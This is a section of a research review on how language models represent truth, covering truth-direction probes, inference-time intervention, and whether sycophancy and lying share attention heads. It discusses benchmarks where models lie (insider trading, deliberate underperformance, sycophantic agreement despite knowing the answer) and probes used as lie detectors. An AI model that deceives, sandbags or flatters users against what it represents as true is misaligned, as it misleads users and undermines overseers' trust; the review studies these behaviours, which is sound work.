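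This work also studies truth rather than honesty, and counts a sentence as false if the sentence leads to a wrong final answer, even if every word of it is correct. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake is not lying, so evidence that reasoning errors have several directions doesn't show whether lies have several directions.

Wang and colleagues ran ITI as a baseline on three models and five sets of maths and coding problems. It raised the score in eight of the 15 comparisons, lowered it in six and left one unchanged, and no change exceeded 2.6 points. TruthX and TruthFlow, two other methods for making models more truthful, lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores on all three maths sets. ITI raised scores much more on questions that require combining several facts, taking an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.4% to 47.3% on one set and from 31.6% to 43.7% on another.

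Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, got far worse results from ITI. They fitted it to maths problems and told the models to answer without showing working, whereas DynaSteer's maths prompts asked for step-by-step solutions. ITI lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and Gemma4-12B fell from 68.4% to 30.3% on the 500 competition problems. An intervention strength close to zero would have left the scores unchanged, so their search for the best strength probably covered only high values. Even so, the gap between the two papers shows how much ITI's effect depends on the prompt and the settings.

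### Whether the chosen heads matter

ITI chooses heads by probe accuracy, but high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses a head. The ranking also does not always identify a small set of heads. *RealControlBench* (2026) found that when the probing task is too easy, hundreds of heads tie for the top accuracy, so the tie-breaking rule determines which 48 heads ITI picks.

Wang and Veitch tested the choice of heads directly on Alpaca-7B, using 16 of its 1,024 heads. With ITI's own vectors, the heads chosen by the probes worked much better than 16 random heads. But the random heads may have failed because of their vectors rather than their location, since a head with a poor probe also gives a poor estimate of the direction.

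To remove that handicap, they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edit adds the vector

(a·o) Σ_k W_k b_k

to the residual stream at each layer. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_k maps head k's vector back to the residual stream, and training sets a and b_k so that true answers become more likely than false ones. The vectors b_k are zero for every head outside the chosen set. The product a·o lets the size of the push depend on the input, which ITI's fixed push cannot do.

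Trained edits to the probe-chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model for truthfulness, and edits to random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five matched the effect of training the whole model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The probe-chosen heads had a slight advantage only on the multiple-choice scores.

The result means that successful steering at a set of heads is weak evidence that truthfulness is located there. It does not show that the model normally uses the random heads, since a trained edit can write a new signal almost anywhere.

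Choosing heads by their effect on the output works better than choosing them by probe accuracy. For each head, Dutta and colleagues estimated how much steering it would favour words that tend to begin correct answers over words that tend to begin wrong ones. They then steered the eight highest-scoring heads in the last layers, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the competition problems from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%.

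This improvement shows that a truth direction can contain differences in how answers are written. The vector came from the difference between correct and incorrect answers, and the correct ones tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", while the wrong ones tended to begin with a dollar sign that opens a formula. Steering with the vector improved accuracy by making the models work through the problem before answering, although they had been prompted not to.

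Replications on other tasks also found little value in choosing heads by how well they separate the classes. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), heads whose average activations differed most between the two classes had no consistent advantage over random heads on 512 test problems. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering the selected heads in a Llama model produced no gain, even though the best head had a probe accuracy of 78.5%.

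By the numbered standard of evidence, ITI's strongest support is for sufficiency, and that support is partial. Li and colleagues showed that adding the vectors makes false answers true, but did not subtract them to see whether true answers became false. They did not remove the heads, so they have no evidence of necessity. Their three models all derive from LLaMA-7B. Later researchers ran the method on other models, but refitted it to tasks in which the label was a correct final answer. None of these experiments gave a model a reason to lie, so they don't show whether a vector that corrects myths would affect a model that has the right answer and is hiding it.

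## Whether one truth direction serves every kind of statement

The gains from inference-time intervention carried over from common misconceptions to trivia and exam questions, but a general honesty mechanism would have to work across a much wider range of subjects, tasks and formats. A truth direction is general over subjects if it separates true statements from false ones on topics that were not used to find it. It is general over tasks if it still works when the model has to do something else, such as check a sum or answer a question. It is general over formats if it works whether a sentence appears alone, after an instruction, or halfway through a conversation.

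Researchers usually measure generality by training a probe on one dataset and recording its AUROC on another, or by comparing the directions of two probes using cosine similarity. Neither measure shows whether the direction affects the model's answers, and most studies of generality don't test this.

### The case for one direction and the case against

Bürger and colleagues argue for one direction. They describe the activation for a statement as

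a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on that topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the direction that reverses under negation. The formula explains why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Such a probe learns t_G + t_P, but true and false negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it scores false ones above true ones.

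Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions on all but one of their topics and tested them on the remaining one. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, although the training data contained neither. A classifier built from the two directions and trained only on simple factual statements detected the model's lies in short scenarios with 94% accuracy. The team found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

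*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against a single truth direction. A model answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A second language model marked the answers, and a probe learned to predict the marks from the first model's activations. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between other pairs, such as biology and arithmetic. Training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did the best weighted sum of the six separate probes. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models, where the directions for science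 questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosine similarities no higher than 0.31.

Bürger and colleagues mostly labelled statements not written by the model according to whether they were true, whereas Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers according to whether they were correct. A model that answers wrongly may represent its answer as true, or may not represent it as either true or false, so a probe for wrong answers may detect doubt, an unfamiliar name or difficult arithmetic. The results from Azizian and colleagues are good evidence that no single linear probe detects every kind of mistake, but they are weaker evidence about honesty, as are results on the reasoning errors that DynaSteer targets.

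The cosine similarities are also weaker evidence against a single truth direction than they appear. Azizian and colleagues call two probes nearly orthogonal if their similarity is below 0.5, but two random directions in their main model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

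Ying and colleagues try to reconcile the two positions. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis holds that a model has general truth directions, narrow ones, and others that work for some kinds of statement but not all. Under this hypothesis, a model could have a general direction even if a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another.

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth. For four of the types, they had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements each, half of them false, and removed ambiguous ones by hand. The examples for the fifth type, ethical truth, came from an existing collection.

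| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong act | "This is not wrong", about the same act |

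The experimenters placed each claim in the assistant's reply, so the model did not choose what to say. They added three existing benchmarks in which models produce their own lies, covering insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. They also added the sycophancy dataset, in which the model switches from its earlier answer to that of a supposed expert. Each sycophantic reply has a control with the same question and user biography, but in which the user prefers the model's earlier answer.

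A model that changes its answer to match an expert's may have been unsure and taken the expert's opinion as evidence, rather than lying. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model, sycophancy affected 8.5% of questions and was more common when the model had been less confident. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two filters. One kept only replies the model gave with a probability above 0.5, and the other kept only questions it had originally answered correctly. The results were similar, which makes honest deference a less likely explanation, although the model could still be unsure at a probability just above 0.5.

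Each probe separated true from false almost perfectly on the kind of data it was trained on, with an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four and on some of the three benchmarks, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, barely better than guessing.

The same probes also scored about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying. In this dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one. That labelling conflicts with defining honesty as saying what the model represents as true. A probe that still detected truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction disrupted whatever signal the probes relied on.

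A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist. However, they tested the joint probe only on new examples from the datasets it was trained on, not on new kinds of statements. When Azizian and colleagues tested joint training on a left-out dataset, it fell short. The joint probe also has to score true statements high in most datasets and low in the expectation-inverted one, so its score cannot depend on truth alone.

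### A better measure of similarity between probes

Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension the same weight, even if the activations hardly vary along it. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations vary along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / (√(w_A · Σ w_A) √(w_B · Σ w_B))

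Suppose the probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem nearly opposed. Weighting each entry by its variance gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the entry on which the probes disagree barely changes. On such activations, the two probes would rank most statements similarly.

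The weighted measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The close fit is not very surprising, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a dataset's own probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The measure therefore nearly restates the transfer result and does not explain why sycophancy differs. But the comparison does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate truth representations.

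### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which are trained only to predict text. In Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the truth datasets reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the model's internal representation of sycophancy away from that of other falsehoods, and that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

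The shift is reasonably well supported for Llama. For two Qwen models it appeared only when the probes had a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than in the main experiments, so it depends partly on how the researcher fits the probe. The explanation of sycophantic behaviour is speculative, because the comparison does not include an intervention. Supporting it would take an experiment that restored the base model's arrangement in a chat model and found less sycophancy. Pandey's results on opinions also suggest that a different direction does not mean a different set of attention heads is at work.

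### Isolating general and narrow directions by repeated projection

To separate general directions from narrow ones, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds a direction, removes it and looks for another:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together and record its direction.
2. Remove the component of every activation along that direction, as in directional ablation.
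3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and all of them are candidates for general truth directions.
4. After removing the general directions, run the same loop on a single dataset. Any direction that still works is a candidate for a narrow one.

The full version also removed directions shared by groups of datasets before step 4. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four remained accurate across the datasets. The narrow directions were accurate on their own datasets and close to chance on most others.

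A joint probe can combine narrow truth directions into one that looks general, and repeated projection does not reveal this. Suppose that turning a false statement into a true one moves the activation along (1, 0) in geography and along (0, 1) in ethics. A joint probe finds (1, 1). Removing it leaves (0.5, −0.5) for geography and (−0.5, 0.5) for ethics, so the next direction found for geography ranks ethical statements backwards. Two separate signals then look like one general direction and one specific to geography. In this simple case the procedure would find no second general direction, so the five that Ying and colleagues found are better evidence of a shared signal than one would be. Separate signals could still produce five if the model stored each signal in several copies and each probe picked up only some of them.

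Ying and colleagues also looked for truth directions shared by some types of statement but not all. They used LEACE to erase one type of truth and then retrained the probes. Probes on the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some types and failed on others. In a mathematical model of these results, most of the capacity was in subspaces shared by three to six datasets, and little was in directions that serve all of them or only one. This complicates both the view that one direction serves every type and the view that each type has its own. But the erasure tested only what probes could still read, so it does not show which directions the language model needs to answer.

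### The causal test

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers in Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

diff = log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

They then compared 14 narrow directions with one general direction. They added each direction, multiplied by −2, to the output of the feed-forward network at layer 15 and recorded how much diff changed. A positive change means the model favoured the correct answer more strongly.

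The narrow directions raised diff by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small: if the model split its probability between the two answers 60 to 40, +0.05 would make the split about 61 to 39, and −0.07 would make it about 58 to 42. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Where it favoured the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions changed the model's confidence but did not reliably flip its answers. Few answers could have been corrected, because the model already favoured the correct one on about nine questions in ten.

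Most of the useful narrow directions made the wrong answer less likely without changing the likelihood of the correct one. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues infer from this that general directions may be good enough to monitor a model but that changing its behaviour seems to require narrow ones.

The result counts against one version of the single-mechanism claim. If one direction governed truthful answers everywhere, and the joint procedure had found it, steering along it should have helped on plain factual questions. The procedure also removed the general directions before extracting the narrow ones, so the narrow directions' effect must come from something outside the general set.

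But the general direction's failure has several other possible explanations. SimpleQA tests only factual recall, and many of the narrow directions came from datasets of facts, so they had an advantage. The general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data, and the narrow sycophancy direction lowered diff even more than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual signals with sycophantic ones. Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction fitted to classify often steers worse than a difference of means, and every direction here came from a classifier. Finally, no result is reported for random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how an effect of 0.05 compares with that of any small disturbance.

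Measuring generality would require testing every direction on every kind of statement, including sycophantic ones. A narrow direction should help mainly on the kind it targets, while a general one should help on all of them, even if a narrow direction does better on each. Ying and colleagues tested directions on only one kind of statement, so their data cannot distinguish a direction that is slightly harmful on every kind from one that is harmful on trivia and useful against sycophancy.

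### Layers, tasks and instructions

How general a truth direction appears to be also depends on where in the model researchers look. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks ranged from simple statements about cities, through negations and counting, to sums with one, two or three operations.

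In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for simple city facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers it began to classify both correctly. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used for their main Llama model, each explained about 33%. After that the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth. For simple facts, this strengthens the case for one direction, because the need for a second direction fades in later layers.

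Harder tasks weaken the case for a single truth direction. Truth became readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step and three-step sums. Similarly, a probe trained on counting statements that need only two facts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained some information about truth that the first probe missed.

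Some of these failures may have occurred because the models could not answer the questions, which Poulis and colleagues did not check. If a model cannot work out a three-step sum, it has no judgment of the result for a probe to detect. Longer statements were also harder, so length could explain part of the decline. Neither problem affects the five-city comparison much, because the probe trained on those lists worked fairly well.

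Adding a question to the prompt also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues presented statements either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes from the two formats were almost perpendicular in many layers. Yet transfer between tasks sometimes improved when the prompt contained the question. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one-step sums classified the three simplest kinds of city statement with an average AUROC of 0.96 without a question and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one.

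A probe trained on sums that classifies statements about cities without error may be detecting the model's planned "yes" or "no" rather than a shared truth direction. This is possible when the prompt asks the model to judge the statement and the probe reads the last token, just before the model answers. In an honest model, the planned answer matches the internal representation of truth, so this experiment cannot distinguish them. Repeating it with a prompt that tells the model to answer falsely would distinguish them, because the answer would reverse and the representation of truth would not.

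### Longer conversations

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether truth probes transfer across formats in two 8-billion-parameter chat models. They put the true and false statements that Bürger and colleagues had collected into fictitious conversations, as things the assistant had said. Probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with the statement. When a little unrelated conversation followed the statement, both these probes and probes trained on the short conversations transferred very poorly.

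The probe read the activation at the last token, so it may have failed because of that position rather than because the truth direction changed. Once the conversation moves on, the last token may not carry information about an earlier lie, even if the model still represents the lie at earlier tokens. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested a remedy that fits this explanation, ending every conversation with the same request to check it for lies. The probe then transferred much better from short to long conversations, though its accuracy on short ones fell slightly. A control request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending.

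A probe used as a lie detector has to read the right token or prompt the model to look back. The failure is almost no evidence for or against a single mechanism, because a general signal could exist and still be absent from the token a researcher reads. These results also overstate how ready the method is for use, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each topic and format before testing. Someone monitoring a single conversation does not have the average needed to do that.

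### How one direction fares as facts become more varied

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) measured how much of the truth signal lies along a single axis. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis is the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest overall. The table compares its AUROC with that of a full probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. CounterFact is a large collection of facts about people, places and products, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of them.

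| Statements | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that one direction captures less of the truth signal when the model does not know the facts, and also when the facts are varied. The table hardly supports the first conclusion, since gaps of 0.051 and 0.062 are too close to distinguish with samples this small. The jump to 0.203 is much better evidence for the second, though the two collections also differ in sentence format, which may explain some of the gap.

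Vicidomini then fitted a separate truth direction for each of 33 relations, such as citizenship, native language and sporting position, and measured the angles between these directions in 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The patterns of angles correlated positively in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. So the truth directions for different relations are distinct but related, and their arrangement is similar across small models from different developers.

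This is a useful replication across models, but like most of the evidence on generality, it concerns whether truth can be read from a model's activations. The interventions changed how readable truth was at later layers, but the study did not measure whether they changed the model's answers.

All 33 relations are facts that a model has to recall. Vicidomini predicts that an axis for arithmetic would fit into the arrangement but agree with it less than the recalled facts agree with one another. He has not yet tested this. Poulis and colleagues found transfer from sums to city facts, which suggests that at least one-step arithmetic would fit.

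## Whether lying and sycophancy share a mechanism

A general honesty mechanism has to cover different kinds of dishonesty as well as different subjects. Sycophancy is a difficult case because truth probes that transfer across many kinds of statements score barely above chance on sycophantic lies. Several researchers have also intervened on sycophancy directly.

### Two accounts of a sycophantic answer

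Suppose a user says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. The model may have missed the error, perhaps because it treated the user's claim as evidence or because the claim stopped it from working out the right answer. Pandey calls this blind agreement. Or the model may have registered that the claim is false and agreed anyway, which Pandey calls registered-but-overridden.

A sycophantic model can reach the same wrong answer through blind agreement or overriding. In the t × d notation, blind agreement occurs when the user's opinion flips the register t. The model then says what it represents as true, so it isn't being dishonest. Overriding is dishonest because t stays correct and the decision d flips. Sycophancy and lying could share the register, the decision or both, but a general honesty mechanism would require them to share the decision.

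### How a user's opinion displaces the right answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a user's statement that a particular wrong option was right. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. Some of this may be copying, because the seven include OPT and Pythia, which were not trained to please users.

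Presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. But attributing the opinion to the user ("I believe") produced 13.6 points more agreement on average than attributing it to somebody else ("they believe"). If the models had treated the opinion as evidence, expertise should have affected agreement more than the pronoun did. The result suggests that agreement depends on whether the opinion is the user's, which fits a decision about what to say better than a mistake about the facts.

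To see where the answer changes, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They compared the four options with

DS(x) = (l_x − min) / (max − min)

where l_x is the score of option x, and min and max are the lowest and highest of the four scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores with and without an opinion were similar up to about layer 10 and separated between layers 16 and 19. From about layer 19, the model favoured the user's option. With the opinion in the prompt, it never formed a strong preference for the correct one.

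This casts some doubt on the idea that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it. However, the logit lens shows only which option the model is starting to favour. The model could represent that the user's claim is wrong along a direction that doesn't yet favour any of the four answer letters.

Wang and colleagues also copied Llama's layer 32 activation from a run without an opinion in the prompt into a run with one, which cut sycophancy by 36%. The reverse patch raised it to 47%. Layer 32 is the model's last, and after it the model only converts the activation into token probabilities. Copying that activation is close to copying the answer, so the patch would have worked whatever mechanism had produced the sycophancy. The result confirms that the opinion has changed the answer by the last layer, but gives little information about how.

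### The attention heads that respond to a wrong claim

Pandey's single-author preprint tests whether the same attention heads respond to errors in different tasks, using twelve open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the second task, the model labels a statement about a different trivia question true or false. Pandey calls this task factual lying, but the model doesn't lie in it, because it only judges a statement that somebody else wrote.

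For each head h, Pandey computed

w_h = ‖o_h(wrong) − o_h(right)‖

where o_h is the average vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and the bars denote length. The most important heads for a task are those with the largest w_h. In a model with N heads, Pandey compared the top √N for each task. For the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B that means the top 15, and two random sets of 15 would share about one head. The sycophancy and true/false tasks shared 13. Across the twelve models the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

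Pandey also ranked heads for instructed lying in seven models by comparing prompts that told the model to assert a wrong answer with prompts that asked for a truthful one.

| Model | Top heads per task | Shared by sycophancy and true/false judgment | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
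| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

The two tasks with the large overlap in the third column both contrast a wrong claim with a right one. Their overlap shows that a model uses many of the same heads to process an error in two formats, which is evidence about the register. Of the three tasks, only instructed lying is defined by dishonest behaviour, and its overlap with sycophancy is 40% or less in five of the seven models.

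Almost any two tasks share some attention heads, because models reuse them. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy shared 13 heads with the true/false task, but only 5 when Pandey replaced that task with one that involved no judgment of correctness. Instructed lying shares 6 heads with sycophancy in that model, barely more than the replacement task does. The results for Qwen3-8B and Mixtral are better evidence for a link between lying and sycophancy.

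The ranking also measures how much a head's output changes, not how much that change affects the model's answer. Pandey patched heads one at a time in three models with up to 8 billion parameters and ranked them by their effect on the answer. By this second ranking, the top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for true/false judgment had 10 heads in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

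### Tracing the connections between heads

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently. Path patching tests this by copying a head's output from another run and passing the copy to only one later component, which measures the effect of a single connection. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on true/false judgment correlated at 0.993. On the 216 connections that Pandey compared across sycophancy, true/false judgment and instructed lying, the correlations were 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, they were 0.988 to 0.995.

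A few strong connections can produce a correlation this high. Suppose four connections have effects of 10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0 in one task, and 8, 0.2, 0 and 0.1 in another. The correlation is above 0.999, even though the effects of the last three connections are negatively correlated. Pandey's results suggest that the effects are concentrated in this way. With all the attention heads in Gemma-2-2B switched off, restoring two of the shared ones returned sycophancy to its normal rate. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the tasks share their strongest connections, but weaker evidence that they share a whole circuit.

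In Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model Pandey traced, the connections from shared heads also matter less for instructed lying than for sycophancy or true/false judgment. For sycophancy, patching these connections restored 2,248 times as much of the gap between two runs as patching other heads' connections. The ratio was 1,732 for true/false judgment and 6 for instructed lying. The two large ratios partly reflect denominators close to zero, but the difference between tasks is hard to explain if all three depend on one mechanism.

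### Silencing the shared heads

Pandey zeroed the outputs of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement with users who were wrong rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true/false task went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing random heads with outputs of similar size had a much smaller effect on the answer. The shared heads therefore help stop this model from agreeing with wrong claims.

Pandey concludes that the model detects the error and agrees anyway, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. Before the intervention, the model rejected 72% of the wrong claims, and silencing the heads made it agree with most of those. In these cases the model had been following the error signal. Pandey's conclusion is about the other 28%, where the model already agreed. Testing it would require showing that the heads still signalled an error in those cases, or that strengthening the signal made the model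 correct the user.

Some of the 28% may not be sycophancy. Gemma-2-2B misclassified 31% of statements in the true/false task, where no user gave an opinion. It may have agreed with many wrong users because it would have made the same mistakes without them.

Accuracy on the true/false task stayed steady when the heads were silenced, which is also a problem for the claim of a shared mechanism. If the heads held the model's only representation of truth, silencing them should have reduced accuracy to chance. Pandey takes the result to mean that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. On that reading, the model needs the heads to resist a user but not to judge a statement, so the two tasks share heads though only one depends on them.

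The heads may instead control whether the model says yes or no. Pandey checked which words the shared direction favours in Gemma, and found "neither" and "none" at one end and "yep", "agreed" and "yes" at the other. Removing the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2-27B raised its agreement with wrong users from 10.5% to 100%, as would happen if the model said yes to everybody. Asking "Am I wrong?" instead of "Am I correct?" would separate the explanations, because a model that had lost its error signal would answer no to a wrong user, while a model with a bias towards yes would answer yes.

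Results in other models were less consistent. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong user, and silencing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 points instead of raising it. Its true/false accuracy was at chance (50%) both before and after, so it can't be used to tell whether the model lost knowledge. In Mistral-7B, removing the true/false direction lowered sycophancy by 14%, although removing an error signal should make a model accept more errors.

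### The failed necessity test in the largest models

Pandey replaced the output of the shared heads with its average in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B (confidence interval −10 to +17) and by 3 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey could not distinguish either change from the effect of removing random heads.

Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, which is plausible because models can compensate for a missing component. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, which would also remove copies written by other heads, raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This supports the redundancy explanation, but it is evidence about a direction rather than about heads, and the directions for the two tasks are only partly aligned. In six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the cosine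 similarity between what a head writes for sycophancy and what it writes for true/false judgment averaged 0.43 to 0.81, and some heads wrote in opposite directions.

### Agreement on matters of opinion

Pandey repeated the head ranking for claims with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highly in the five models tested. But the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with cosine similarities below 0.14. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks lowered agreement with opinions by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, but shifted Gemma-2-2B's token scores slightly towards agreement.

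Pandey therefore claims no consistent role for these heads in opinion agreement. This shows that two behaviours can share highly ranked heads without depending on them in the same way, which is a reason for caution about the factual results too. It also means that the heads do more than carry a truth signal, since these opinions have no truth value.

### Sycophancy before and after further training

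Meta produced Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B, with updated chat training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of top attention heads shared between sycophancy and true/false judgment fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

Removing the sycophancy direction also had a larger effect in the newer model. Pandey describes the update as masking the circuit without removing it. The update may instead have taught the model to rely more on the error signal, since removing the direction changed its answers more. On either reading, the signal remained and the update changed how the model uses it.

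The result was similar when sycophancy increased. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B. The ranking of its heads for sycophancy still matched their ranking for true/false judgment about as closely as before.

Pandey then used DPO to reduce sycophancy. The 1,000 training pairs included cases where the user was right, so that the models would not learn to disagree with everyone. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts still detected false statements almost as well as before. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. A control that shuffled the preferences changed the AUROCs by at most 0.002.

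These comparisons are better evidence for a separate decision than the silencing experiment is. Training greatly raised or lowered how often the models agreed with wrong users, but it barely changed the part of the model that responds to errors. However, the probe result shows only that the signal can still be read.

### Evidence that sycophancy has several parts

Other work suggests that sycophancy is not a single behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise, such as calling a professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 neutral attempts, which largely rules out ignorance as the reason it repeated false claims.

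In Qwen3-30B, the difference-of-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points across layers, compared with 1.0 point for the most affected of the other behaviours. Steering towards praise was similarly selective, and two smaller models showed the same pattern. The effects were smaller on harder questions about common misconceptions, where steering strongly against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation only from 49.8% to 45.3%.

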